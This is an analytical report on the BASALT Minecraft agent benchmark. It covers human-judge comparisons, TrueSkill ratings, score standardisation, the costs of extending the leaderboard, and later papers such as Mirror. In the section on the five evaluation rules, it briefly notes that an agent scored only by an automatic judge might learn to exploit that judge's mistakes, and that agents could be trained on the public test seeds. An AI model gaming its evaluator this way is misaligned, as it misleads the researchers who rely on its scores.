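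The comparisons cover 17 agents: 13 teams from the contest, the baseline, the random agent and the two human players. For each comparison, the file gives the agents' names, the videos and all the answers, so a user can watch what a judge saw and decide whether they agree with the judge's answers.

### What the detailed answers add

A developer can see from the overall verdict that an agent lost, and the other questions can help explain why. For example, the locations and pictures of GoUp's waterfalls may have received low ratings because the team trained a recogniser to find mountain tops but none to judge whether a view is attractive.

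These ratings are less certain than the overall ranking because Milani and colleagues used only 394 comparisons for the detailed analysis, all among six of the agents: the two humans, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each agent appeared in about 33 per task. The snowball error also affects the picture question. Still, a gap large enough to show up in 33 comparisons is probably real, and the error can't explain the poor locations.

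In the cave task, judges found that GoUp's agent searched reasonably well and went to places where caves are likely, but still had trouble finding one. Milani and colleagues suspect that its recogniser fails to spot caves. If so, the team should improve the recogniser rather than the way the agent moves. The team could not have learned this from the agent's overall score in the task, 0.31.

The random agent serves as a check on the judges' answers. It should score badly on every question except the one about harming the village, since it achieves too little to do much damage. If it scored well on the style of its houses, something would be wrong with the judges or the form. The harm question means little on its own, because an agent could get a perfect score by standing still.

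Milani and colleagues used a program to classify the written reasons as positive, neutral or negative, but the results were less informative. When one of the two players was human, about 92% of the reasons were positive. The share was 74% for comparisons with GoUp, 66% for UniTeam and 63% for the random agent, and these three shares did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A reason usually mentions both players, and a judge may praise the winner while complaining about the loser. One judge preferred a player for building a house but added that he "failed to use the appropriate type of block".

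### The five evaluation rules

Outside a contest, nobody checks entries before they appear in a paper, so Milani and colleagues set out five rules for reporting results on BASALT.

Agents may observe only the pixels on the screen, so researchers can't give an agent a list of nearby blocks, which would make finding a cave trivial. Researchers may read other information from the game during development. This wording arguably lets them train an agent with a reward calculated from the game's internal state, as long as the finished agent sees only pixels, but the contest did not allow such rewards.

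Researchers may not change the game environments. Otherwise someone could remove the monsters or flatten the ground, then compare the resulting agent with others that had to deal with monsters and uneven ground.

Researchers may simplify the agent's set of actions by hand, but only if they do the same for all the methods they compare. An agent with ten useful actions learns faster than one with the full keyboard and mouse, and readers might wrongly credit its success to the learning method. Researchers can follow this rule for agents they train themselves, but not for the 17 on the leaderboard, whose videos have already been recorded. GoUp's agent, for example, used fixed sequences of actions to put up walls. If a new agent beats one of these 17, the reason may be a difference in their actions.

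Researchers must all use the listed test seeds and calculate ratings with TrueSkill. Otherwise, they might pick worlds with a cave next to the starting point, or whichever rating formula put their new agent highest. The seeds are now public, so an agent could be trained on them, which would give it an unfair advantage. The rule that these are "hold-out" seeds depends entirely on researchers' honesty.

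People have to carry out the final evaluation. Milani and colleagues encourage researchers to develop automatic judges for quick feedback, and hope they will train them on the released comparisons. But if a paper reported only an automatic judge's score, its agent might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The contest organisers could inspect the code and retrain the winning entries, but the benchmark has no procedure for either check. The rules mainly help readers, who can ask whether a paper followed them. Milani and colleagues concede that releasing everything may lead researchers to tailor their methods to these four tasks. Scores could then rise without broader progress on similar tasks, and none of the five rules would prevent this.

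### Where the files are

The judgements are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. They have a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to the record if its web address changes. The demonstrations are on an OpenAI server and have no DOI. The code is on GitHub. The data carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them.

A practical reason for using OpenAI's server was that it allowed downloads from the command line. The organisers first shared about 12 GB of sample data through a Microsoft file-sharing folder, and an entrant complained in the AIcrowd forum thread *[Request] Dummy data location* that the folder didn't allow such downloads. An organiser replied that the full dataset would use the same storage as OpenAI's other VPT data.

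This arrangement makes the demonstrations the most vulnerable part of the release. If OpenAI moves or deletes the files, the links stop working. A changed file would also be hard to detect, because OpenAI's documented format for index files includes only a base address and a list of file names. Zenodo, by contrast, publishes a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the contents do. The VPT models are on the same server as the demonstrations, so a user could lose both the demonstrations and the model for the training example at once. The stored judgements would survive, but nobody could train a new agent the way the example does.

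An older Minecraft dataset from the same research community has some protection against this. *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024) is an 8.6 GB backup on Zenodo of parts of the 2019 recordings. The licence allows anyone to make a full backup of the BASALT demonstrations, but it would need about 75 times as much storage.

The GitHub repository and the two downloads have not been confirmed to work as of October 2026, so researchers should try all three before planning an experiment. They should also look at the recordings themselves rather than the sample videos in the documentation for MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft. Those videos come from version 0.4 of the dataset, not the current version, 1.0.

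## How a new agent gets a place on the BASALT leaderboard

To add an agent to the leaderboard, a researcher records it on the test seeds and has judges compare its videos with the stored videos of the old agents. A program then uses the old and new judgements to calculate a TrueSkill rating for every agent on each task. A formula combines each agent's four task ratings into one score.

### How TrueSkill updates a rating

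Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players of similar skill on its Xbox gaming service. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel represent a player's estimated skill as a bell curve. Its mean μ is the best guess, and its standard deviation σ is the uncertainty of that guess. On Xbox, every new player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.33.

A player's performance varies from game to game, so the model draws it from another bell curve, centred on the player's skill, with a standard deviation β of 25/6, or about 4.17. Whoever performs better wins. If A's skill is 4.17 points above B's, A wins 76% of the time.

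Suppose A beats B, and leave draws aside for now. The program calculates

c² = 2β² + σA² + σB²

t = (μA − μB) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t)

w = v(v + t),

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. A's mean then rises by vσA²/c, and B's mean falls by vσB²/c. Each agent's σ² shrinks by the fraction wσ²/c², calculated with that agent's own σ. A surprising win gives a large v and so a large change in the means, whereas v is close to zero when a strong favourite wins.

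For example, suppose a new agent with an uncertainty of 8.33 beats an established agent with an uncertainty of 1, and both have a mean of 25. Then c² is about 105, c is about 10.3, t is 0, v is 0.80 and w is 0.64. The new agent's mean rises by 0.80 × 69.4 / 10.3, or 5.4 points, to 30.4, and its uncertainty falls to 6.3. The established agent's mean falls by less than 0.1, to 24.9, and its uncertainty hardly changes. The new agent's mean changes 69 times as much as the established agent's because its σ² is 69 times as large.

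In this model, a draw happens when the two performances differ by less than a margin ε, which Herbrich and colleagues calculate from the share of games that end in a draw. Draws made up 37% of BASALT's 2022 judgements, which would make ε 2.8 points. A win would then raise the mean of the new agent in the example from 25 to 31.7, with an uncertainty of 6.1. A draw would leave the mean at 25 but cut the uncertainty to 5.0. Although a draw doesn't show which agent is better, it leaves less uncertainty because it places the new agent's rating close to its opponent's, while a win places it only somewhere above.

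A draw makes the program more certain that the two agents are equal. This is reasonable if the judge watched both videos and found the attempts equally good, but not if the judge clicked "draw" to save time.

The Xbox version also has a drift setting. Because people get better or worse at a game, the program adds (25/300)², or about 0.007, to σ² before each match. Recorded agents don't change, so their drift should be zero. With the Xbox value, an agent's uncertainty would level off at about 0.75 to 0.8, no matter how many evenly matched comparisons the judges made. Shah and colleagues report a typical uncertainty of around 0.7 in 2021, close enough to this floor to suggest that the leaderboard may have used the Xbox value. Milani and colleagues refer readers to the evaluation server's code for details of the procedure. Anyone who extends the leaderboard should check the drift setting there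 before paying for extra comparisons.

TrueSkill processes the judgements one at a time and, after each one, replaces the updated skill estimates with the nearest bell curves. The order of the judgements can therefore change the ratings slightly, as with Elo.

### Whether TrueSkill is better than Elo for this

Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo partly because Elo was made for two-player games. With TrueSkill, judges could rank three or more videos at once, which might be cheaper. But BASALT's judges compare only two videos at a time, so the benchmark has not yet benefited from this. Elo can also be adapted to games with more players, as Herbrich and colleagues did for their tests by treating each game as a set of two-player matches and averaging the results.

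Milani and colleagues also correctly point out that Elo doesn't measure the uncertainty in its ratings. TrueSkill does, as do other systems. Glicko, which predates TrueSkill and was developed by the statistician Mark Glickman, keeps a mean and a variance for each player, and a Bradley–Terry fit can come with error bars.

Their best argument is that a new agent's rating should change quickly and an established agent's slowly. Under Elo, the loser drops by as many points as the winner gains. With the common setting of K = 24, a win between two equally rated players moves each rating by 12 points. If a new agent beats GoUp's agent, GoUp's rating falls as far as the newcomer's rises, although hundreds of comparisons support GoUp's rating and only one supports the newcomer's. This would be a serious fault in a leaderboard where people add agents one at a time.

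Draws may be an equally good reason to use TrueSkill instead of Elo, though Milani and colleagues don't list them. Elo counts a draw as half a win, however often draws occur. TrueSkill has a margin that can be set to match the observed draw rate, which matters when more than a third of the verdicts are draws.

The evidence that TrueSkill predicts results better than Elo is mixed. Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on thousands of games from a trial of the shooting game *Halo 2*. In two-player games, the format most like BASALT's, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. In small team games, Elo did slightly better. The researchers then took the 20% of games that each system rated as most even and used the other system to predict the results. In two-player games, Elo was wrong on 41% of the games selected using TrueSkill, while TrueSkill was wrong on only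 31% of those selected using Elo. TrueSkill was thus better at identifying even matches, which helps in choosing which agents to compare.

Elo could still produce a usable ranking of the original 17 agents, since each has hundreds of comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the judgements at once might suit a fixed set of recordings better, because the order of the judgements would not matter.

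### Choosing which agents to compare

A comparison adds little information if its result is easy to predict. For the 2021 contest, Shah and colleagues proposed choosing the matches expected to add the most information and stopping once the ranking was reasonably stable. The 2022 site later chose matches in much the same way.

Under the update formula, the reduction in σ² depends heavily on which agents are compared. When a new agent meets an established agent with the same mean of 25, the new agent's σ² falls by 42%, whichever wins. If the established agent's mean is 40, the new agent has only a 7% chance of winning, and its σ² falls by 19% on average, mostly because a loss was so likely. For two established agents with equal means and uncertainties of 1, σ² falls by less than 2%.

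A program that assigns judges to the most uncertain pairs gives a new agent most of the comparisons at first and increasingly picks opponents close to it in skill, so nobody has to decide in advance which of the 17 old agents it should face. Once the new agent's uncertainty has fallen to the level of the others, money starts going to comparisons between old agents again, so the researcher should watch for this and stop collecting comparisons.

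Anyone who rewrites this part of the code shouldn't simply copy the matchmaking formula from Xbox. Herbrich and colleagues calculate the quality of a match from the chance of a draw:

q = √(2β² / c²) × exp(−(μA − μB)² / (2c²)).

They remark that looking for good matches is the same as looking for informative ones, because both depend on an unpredictable result, but this is true only of the means, not of the uncertainties. Two established agents with equal means get a match quality of 0.97, whereas the new agent and its equally rated opponent get 0.57. A program that always picked the highest quality would therefore have judges compare agents whose ratings are already well known before comparing the new one.

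### From four ratings to one score

The ratings on different tasks have different spreads, so the organisers standardise them before combining them. For each task, they take the mean μ of every agent's TrueSkill curve and ignore the uncertainties. With m for the average of these means across the pool and s for their standard deviation, an agent's score on the task is

(μ − m) / max(s, 1).

Milani and colleagues then add up the four task scores. Their table gives the average instead, which puts the agents in the same order.

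The score leaves out uncertainty, so a new agent can rank highly after a lucky start. After its one win, the new agent in the earlier example has a mean of 30.4 and would rank above its opponent, whose mean is 24.9. Xbox avoids this by displaying μ − 3σ, a level that the player's skill almost certainly exceeds. With that formula, the new agent would score 11.4 and its opponent 21.9. Researchers who add an agent to BASALT should therefore publish its uncertainty along with its score.

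The divisor has a lower limit of 1 because, on tasks where all the agents perform about equally, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn noise into large differences. This limit determined who won the 2021 contest. In the table that Shah and colleagues published, the house scores range only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.09. These differences are far smaller than the typical uncertainty of 0.7. The cave and animal-pen scores also have standard deviations below 1, so the limit applied to them too. Under the formula in the original proposal, which had no limit, the house scores would have counted 11 times as much. Obsidian, which came second, would have won with 1.28, and KAIROS, the actual winner, would have come fourth with 0.48.

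Standardising also makes every score depend on which other agents are in the pool. Suppose four agents have ratings of 20, 24, 26 and 30 on a task. Their average is 25 and their standard deviation is 4.16, so the top agent scores (30 − 25) / 4.16 = 1.20. If an agent with a rating of 40 joins, the average rises to 28 and the standard deviation to 7.62. The agent at 30 then drops to (30 − 28) / 7.62 = 0.26, although its rating hasn't changed.

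The same effect probably explains why GoUp's overall score is 2.09 in the text of the 2022 report but 0.73 in the table.

The table shows 15 agents, whose scores on each task add up to between 1.5 and 1.8. Each total would be zero if the table covered the whole pool. The released judgements cover 17 agents, and two missing teams with scores of about −0.8 each would account for the difference. If the scores of all 17 have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a reader can remove the two humans and the random agent and standardise the other 14 again. GoUp's scores then become 1.23 for caves, 2.56 for waterfalls, 1.79 for animal pens and 2.77 for houses, with an average of 2.09. Most likely, the organisers first calculated the scores without the humans and the random agent, then updated the table but not the text.

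So the winner scores 0.73 or 2.09 from the same judgements, depending on whether the pool includes three agents that never competed (the humans and the random agent). Removing them also changes the order. In the table, KAIROS is ninth with an average of −0.36 and the team Miner007 is tenth with −0.37. Without the three agents, Miner007 moves ahead, with −0.18 against −0.31 for KAIROS. This happens because removing them shrinks the spread on the animal-pen task more than on the others, so that task counts for more, and Miner007 did better on it than KAIROS.

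A researcher who adds an agent can avoid most of this by keeping m and s at their 2022 values for each task. The old scores then change only slightly, because the ratings themselves shift a little, and the new agent's score is on the same scale. The researcher should also report the unstandardised TrueSkill ratings, so that readers can standardise them over a different pool.

### What it costs to add an agent

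The 3,049 valid comparisons from 2022 cost $4.87 each, and the worker received $3.75 of that. The rest presumably covered Mechanical Turk's fees, any rejected answers that had already been paid for, and bonuses for workers who helped find faults in the form.

Each comparison involves two agents, so each of the 17 agents appeared in about 3,049 × 2 / 17 = 359 comparisons, or 90 per task. Giving one more agent the same number of comparisons costs about $1,750 and takes about 32 hours of judges' time. Judging all 18 agents from scratch at the same rate would take about 3,230 comparisons and cost about $15,700. Reusing the stored judgements therefore saves almost $14,000, or 89%.

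Placing a new agent still costs twice the contest average of $873 per agent, because each comparison in the contest helped to place two unknown agents, whereas a comparison now mostly helps to place only one.

A rough placing is much cheaper. With the Xbox settings, no drift and no draws, about 25 comparisons per task against evenly matched opponents would reduce a new agent's uncertainty from 8.33 to about 1.5, at a cost of around $490 for all four tasks. The full 90 would reduce it to about 0.8. Halving it again would take roughly four times as many comparisons.

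Another problem is the small number of videos, which more comparisons don't fix. The new agent makes one attempt on each of the 10 or 11 seeds per task, so in 90 comparisons judges see each of its videos eight or nine times. TrueSkill treats every comparison as a new attempt. Suppose the agent finds a cave in three of ten worlds. Its true success rate could easily be 15% or 45%, but the judges keep seeing the same three successes. TrueSkill then reports a small uncertainty, which is right for these ten videos but too low for how the agent would perform in other worlds.

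Running the new agent on more seeds would help only if the old agents had recordings from the same seeds. GoUp, UniTeam and several other teams have published their code, so a researcher could try to run their agents in new worlds. That takes much more work than downloading the stored videos, and the old code may no longer work.

### Whether new judges apply the old standard

The saving depends on treating the old and new judgements as if the same group of people had made them. The Mechanical Turk workers made the old judgements between November 2022 and January 2023, and a researcher who recruits judges in late 2026 will get mostly different people.

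Shah and colleagues expected another round of judging to give similar and consistent results, though not identical numbers. The two contests offer little support for this. The few public votes in 2021 differed from the contractors' verdicts, and the change of judges may have caused the drop in draws in 2022.

A change in judging standards is hard to notice in this design because the new agent appears in every new comparison and in none of the old ones. If the new judges care more about damage to the village, for example, an agent that tramples farms gets a lower rating than it would have got in 2022, while old agents that did the same keep the ratings they got from more lenient judges. In the data, this looks exactly like a worse agent. If the new judges are careless and call too many draws, the new agent's rating moves towards those of its opponents, which helps a weak agent and hurts a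 strong one.

A researcher can avoid some differences between the old and new judges. The release includes the Minecraft quiz in a format that works on Mechanical Turk, so new judges can take the same test. They can also watch the same example videos of good attempts, so that both groups share an idea of what "good" means. Correcting the snowball mistake on the waterfall form would give the new judges different instructions from the old ones, but leaving it in may confuse them as much as it confused the old judges.

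The written reasons may also have become a weaker check on careless workers, because by 2026 a worker who has not watched the videos can ask a chatbot to write a plausible one.

To check for a shift in judgments, the researcher can have the new judges redo some old comparisons, mixed in with the new agent's without telling the judges which are which. The researcher has to choose the old pairs by hand, because a site that selects pairs with uncertain results will almost never pick lopsided ones.

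Several of the pairs should include the random agent. If the new judges often prefer it to a human player, they aren't paying attention. But attentive judges with different tastes would all reject the random agent, so these pairs can't reveal a change in standards. To detect one, the researcher needs pairs of agents with different strengths, such as GoUp and UniTeam on the cave task, where neither is clearly better on everything.

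It's better to compare how often each agent wins than to count how many individual verdicts changed. Two judges from 2022 would also have disagreed on some videos, and unless we know how often, we can't tell whether 75% agreement between the old and new judges is good or bad.

Even then, the test detects only large differences. Suppose the old judges preferred one agent to another in 70 of 100 comparisons with a winner. If the new judges also make 100 such comparisons, they would have to prefer that agent in fewer than about 57 or more than about 83 for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. A fall from 70% to 57% is about two points on the TrueSkill scale, so a shift in standards could move the new agent by more than twice its reported uncertainty of 0.8 and still go undetected.

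If the verdicts differ, or if the claim is important, the researcher can leave out the old judgements. New judges could compare the new agent, the random agent, the supplied baseline, GoUp and one of the humans with one another. At 359 appearances per agent, this takes about 900 comparisons and costs about $4,400. That is two and a half times the price of adding the agent to the old judgements, but less than a third of the price of starting again. The new agent is ranked among five agents instead of 18, but the same people have judged all five.

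Many papers need even less than this. To show only that a new training method beats behavioural cloning, a researcher can have the same judges compare the two agents directly, without using any old judgements.

### When the new agent beats everyone

Comparisons can measure an agent accurately only if some of its opponents are about as good as it is. The 2022 pool has a wide gap near the top, between GoUp's agent and the weaker human. An agent that beats every other program and loses to both humans would land in this gap. Judges could establish its rank quickly, but they would need many comparisons with predictable outcomes to find out whether it is closer to GoUp's agent or to the humans.

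If the agent also wins every comparison with the humans, its best-fitting rating under the Bradley–Terry model is infinite. TrueSkill keeps the rating finite by starting every agent from the same bell curve around 25, but the result is partly arbitrary. Suppose a new agent wins every match against opponents with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, with no draws or drift. Its mean is 30.4 after one win, 36.6 after ten, and about 40 after 90, when its uncertainty is still about 2. The rating depends heavily on the starting curve and on how many comparisons the researcher paid for, so it can't measure how much better the agent is.

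Such an agent would also lower most other agents' standardised scores, as the agent at 40 did in the invented example. It would be more useful to report how often judges preferred the agent to each human and how many comparisons they made. To measure anything beyond human level, researchers would need to add stronger opponents to the pool, such as recordings of better Minecraft players on the same seeds.

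## What later papers kept and dropped when they used BASALT

Researchers can reuse BASALT's demonstrations, seeds and old videos without hiring any judges. Ryu, Chen and colleagues at MIT did so in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026). They trained an agent called Mirror on the BASALT demonstration videos and tested it on the 11 released seeds. BASALT's rules require people to make the final evaluation, but the team used its own success criteria instead.

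### How Mirror learns from video

Mirror needs only the video of a demonstration, whereas behavioural cloning also needs a record of which keys the demonstrator pressed. Mirror combines a planner, which generates video of what should happen next, with an action model, which works out which keys and mouse movements would make it happen.

The planner is a video model from Nvidia with 14 billion parameters. Given what the agent has seen so far, it generates video of the next 1.6 seconds as they might look on a skilled player's screen. Ryu and colleagues trained it further on 2,946 hours of Minecraft recordings that OpenAI had collected for VPT, and then on the BASALT demonstrations for each task.

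The action model starts without knowing the controls. It guesses which action would produce the planned frames, and the agent carries out that guess with some random noise added. Early in training, the screen then usually shows something different from the plan. The attempt is still a valid training example, because the agent's action really did lead from the old frame to the new one. Training minimises

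L(θ) = −E[log p(a | frames so far, next frame)],

where a is the action the agent took and the next frame is the one that actually appeared. This is the behavioural-cloning loss with the next frame added to the input, and with the agent's own actions in place of a person's.

The noise keeps the action model from converging on the same action for every observation. It also helps the agent get past steps it has never completed before. Suppose the plan shows water pouring out of the bucket, but the action model hasn't learned which button does that. The planner keeps generating the same scene until the noise happens to produce the right button press, and the action model then learns from that success.

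This training took five hours of game time, or 360,000 steps. The only keyboard or mouse data it used from the BASALT demonstrations was the press of the escape key that ended an attempt. That key press isn't visible in the video, so the researchers trained the planner to generate a grey screen at that point.

### Success rates instead of judges

Ryu and colleagues report these success rates, in which "action labels" are records of what human players pressed:

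| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, with action labels | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, without action labels | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning on VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They also tested four models that follow written instructions. These found caves in 36% to 45% of attempts and failed at everything else.

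According to the abstract, Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the BASALT tasks. The table supports this only for caves. GoUp's agent, which relies on scripts for building, equals Mirror on waterfalls and beats it on pens and houses. If each percentage is based on 11 attempts, GoUp succeeded in 20 of 44 attempts and Mirror, without action labels, succeeded in 13.

The older agents' results come from the videos that Milani and colleagues released, so the MIT team did not have to run any of the 2022 code. This is a good use of stored recordings because old and new agents faced the same worlds, and a reader can download the old videos and check the scores.

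The results for pens and houses are harder to check, because the appendix defines success only for the cave and waterfall tasks. An agent succeeds at the cave task if it enters a cave or a ravine, and at the waterfall task if it pours out the water and the waterfall is in view in the last frame. For houses, a reader can't tell whether the 91% includes buildings that clash with the village, or whether damage to the village counted against an agent.

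Both published definitions leave out part of the original task. In the contest, an agent had to recognise that it was in a cave and end the attempt there, but Mirror only has to enter one. If Mirror runs out of time with its waterfall in view, that counts as taking the picture, and the waterfall doesn't have to be beautiful or the view scenic.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that BASALT's criteria are deliberately fuzzy, and say they used objective ones "for fairness". Fixed criteria hold every agent to the same standard, even when the judges change, but someone still has to decide whether a hollow in a hillside is a cave. Ryu and colleagues don't say in the appendix who made these decisions or whether those people knew which agent they were watching.

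### Where success rates and ratings disagree

GoUp's agent has both a success rate from 2026 and a rating from the 2022 judges. The last column below shows its rating on a scale where the random agent is 0% and the lower-rated of the two human players is 100%.

| Task | GoUp's success rate | People's success rate | GoUp's rating | Lower human rating | GoUp's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 36% | 95% | 0.31 | 1.94 | 56% |
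| Waterfall | 36% | 100% | 1.21 | 1.94 | 77% |
| Animal pen | 18% | 95% | 0.28 | 2.46 | 39% |
| House | 91% | 100% | 1.11 | 2.28 | 66% |

GoUp's success rate came closest to people's on the house task and was far below theirs on the waterfall task, but the judges thought GoUp came closest to people on the waterfall task.

The house-building task shows most clearly what a success rate misses. GoUp's agent would have tied with the human players in about ten worlds out of eleven if the judges had cared only about whether a house was standing at the end, but they rated its houses at 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two humans. The agent's script puts up walls and a door in a fixed sequence, while the task is to build a house in the style of the village. Milani and colleagues had warned about losing this kind of information when they contrasted BASALT with MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark that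 records only success or failure.

Success rates also hide differences between agents that fail. UniTeam and the behavioural-cloning baseline both score 0% on houses, but the judges rated UniTeam at 0.04 and the baseline at −0.42. Mirror's 0% on pens and houses is therefore hard to interpret. An agent that herded a cow towards a half-finished fence would get the same score as one that stood still.

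The two measures agree much better on caves. Both rank UniTeam first among these four 2022 agents and GoUp second, ahead of KAIROS and the baseline.

Mirror has no place on the 2022 leaderboard, because TrueSkill needs comparisons and nobody has compared Mirror's videos with the others. A success rate can't be converted into a rating. But Mirror played the same seeds, so judges could still make the comparisons if the researchers released all the recordings. At the 2022 prices, fully ranking Mirror would cost about $1,750. Training the planner on the VPT recordings alone took about 4,700 hours on Nvidia H200 graphics cards, which would cost $9,400 at $2 an hour, so money probably wasn't the main obstacle. Setting up the website and recruiting judges takes time, and reviewers may not insist on the comparisons.

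### What eleven worlds can show

The agents' percentages in the table are all rounded multiples of one eleventh, which fits one attempt on each of 11 seeds. The 95% for people fits 21 successes in 22 attempts, which could be two players on the same number of seeds. Mirror's 82% on caves would then be nine successes out of 11, and UniTeam's 64% would be seven.

The paper gives no error bars for these figures. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for such small samples. For nine successes out of 11, it gives an upper limit of 105%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

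[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives these ranges:

| Successes out of 11 | Reported as | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–26% |
| 4 | 36% | 15–65% |
| 7 | 64% | 35–85% |
| 9 | 82% | 52–95% |
| 10 | 91% | 62–98% |

Mirror's lead over UniTeam on caves could easily be chance. If the two agents were equally good and had 16 successes between them in 22 attempts, they would differ by two or more successes about 64% of the time. Comparing them world by world doesn't help much, because even if Mirror succeeded everywhere UniTeam did, its lead would come from only two worlds. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 82% and 64% would require about 95 attempts per agent, and the release has only 11 of UniTeam's.

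The evidence on waterfalls is stronger. Mirror's four successes wouldn't be conclusive against a single rival with none, but eight other agents without hand-written building scripts also scored 0%. If each had 11 attempts, they had no successes in 88. If Mirror were no better than these eight, the chance of all four successes being Mirror's would be less than one in 10,000.

Ryu and colleagues also report that action labels give Mirror a small additional gain, but in this table the gain is only one more cave and one more waterfall, which is not evidence of an improvement. The success rates also can't show that people build better houses than GoUp's script, although the judges saw a clear difference. GoUp's agent and the two human players failed only once between them in 33 attempts, and if all three were equally reliable, that failure would be GoUp's a third of the time.

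### Other papers that used BASALT

UniTeam's members reused the contest's ratings of their agent as the human evaluation in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024). This required no new judging and is sound, because the judges had watched the same method. But the ratings don't cover the paper's other agents, such as larger versions of VPT that the researchers had trained on cave demonstrations.

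For those, they built an automatic test by training an image classifier to recognise caves. It was right on 97.9% of the frames in a validation set. An agent succeeded if the classifier detected a cave continuously for more than five seconds. The researchers disabled the escape key, so agents no longer had to decide when to stop. They also picked 20 worlds of their own, because the official seeds were not public until Milani and colleagues published them with the benchmark in December 2023.

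UniTeam's search-based agent found a cave in 43% of attempts, and the best behavioural-cloning agent in 33%. Malato and colleagues say that their agent clearly wins, but with three runs in each of 20 worlds, these rates amount to about 26 and 20 successes out of 60, a gap that chance could easily produce. The Mirror paper gives UniTeam's agent a success rate of 64%. The two papers use different worlds and definitions of success, and because the 64% comes from only 11 attempts, chance alone could also explain the difference. Cave success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable.

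As of October 2026, no paper seems to have run the full workflow, with new human judges, since the package came out in 2023. An obscure thesis or workshop paper may have done so.

The closest case, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), predates the package. The KAIROS team set up its own website, where people watched two videos of the same task and answered three questions. The team then calculated TrueSkill ratings on all four tasks. The four agents it compared were all its own, so the ratings show which design worked best but not how it compares with other teams' agents.

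Citations also suggest that few researchers have used the benchmark. The University of Bath's page for the BEDD paper by Milani and colleagues lists three citations. The count comes from the citation service SciVal, which may miss preprints, so the true number is probably higher. But a paper can cite BEDD without using its data. *PLAICraft* (2025), which presents a Minecraft dataset with speech, cites it only as related work. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the 2022 contest, repeats the contest report's mistaken figure of 600 hours of demonstrations.

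Other Minecraft researchers have moved to automatic scoring. *MineStudio* (2024) covers the same steps as the BASALT package, from data to evaluation, but uses a vision-language model to analyse the videos. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) lists MineStudio and two other packages, but not BASALT, as the public benchmarks for Minecraft.

*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores agents by milestones that a program checks, such as whether the agent holds a certain item or whether enough objects are inside a marked box. Such a rule could confirm that two cows are in a pen, but not that a house suits its village. Even simple rules are hard to get right. AI models wrote the tasks and their scoring rules, and human reviewers rejected 226 of the 1,039 tasks they checked because the task was poorly designed or a rule didn't measure what it should. The people in this study did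 not compare agents.

Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, go further and decline to compare their agent with most others. Their agent writes programs that call ready-made functions, such as one that walks to a given place, while many other agents press keys. They consider a direct comparison sound only if both agents use the same software to control the game, have compatible actions and report comparable measures. Their own measure is the number of rounds an agent needs to unlock a tool, which doesn't apply to agents that don't work in such rounds.

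Their caution makes sense for comparing learning methods, because an agent that can call a walking function has an easier problem. Human judges would remove one of the three obstacles, since they can watch any two videos and say which agent built the better house. But they couldn't tell whether the winner had learned more or had better tools.

### A baseline that stopped running

On the AIcrowd forum for BASALT's 2021 contest, a user reported an error in the supplied behavioural-cloning baseline. An organiser replied that the code had worked when it was released, but that updates to other software had probably broken it. The organiser's "wild guess" was that a change in *imitation*, the library that supplied the learning method, had caused the error. The organiser advised users to check their installed versions against the list that came with the baseline or, if that failed, to install an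 older version of *imitation* by hand. The organiser later pointed to a version that "could work", judging by the date of one of its files.

The 2023 training example uses the same library, so it could break in the same way.

Pinning versions would probably have prevented the 2021 error. An installation list that pins a library gives its exact version, so everyone gets the same code instead of the newest release. The list also has to pin the libraries that *imitation* depends on, because any of them can change. Even a complete list fails if an old version disappears from the download server or, like the PyTorch version that VPT requires, no longer works with current software.

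A container solves more of these problems because it packages the code with Python, the libraries and most of the operating system, so a later update can't change them. But the organisers would have to store the finished container. If they published only build instructions that didn't pin the versions, a new build would download the latest releases and could fail as the baseline did. A container also depends on the host machine's graphics driver, and a PyTorch version from 2021 may not support cards that came out later, such as the H200.

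Neither method protects files that the code downloads as it runs, such as the demonstrations and VPT models on OpenAI's server. Old versions are also hard to combine with new ones. For example, a video planner from 2026 and the 2021 baseline may need different versions of PyTorch, so a researcher who wants to use both would have to run them as separate programs.

The stored videos avoid most of this, since any computer can play them. Ryu and colleagues could include GoUp, UniTeam and KAIROS in their table four years after the contest even if none of the original code still ran. But someone would have to get the code working again to test those agents in a twelfth world.

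## AlpacaFarm and the use of simulated judges

Researchers who reuse BASALT have mostly done without human judges. For chatbots, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to make the comparisons instead. The package covers the whole workflow, including example answers, training code, simulated judges and an automatic score. It is meant to help researchers choose between training methods cheaply. They then retrain the methods that work in simulation on human comparisons.

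### The data and the training methods

In AlpacaFarm, a demonstration is a written instruction with an example answer. The demonstrations come from an earlier Stanford project, Alpaca. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more, for less than $500. A chatbot trained on these examples learns to imitate text-davinci-003, including its tendency to give short answers.

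Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of the examples into fixed sets, so that every method gets the same data:

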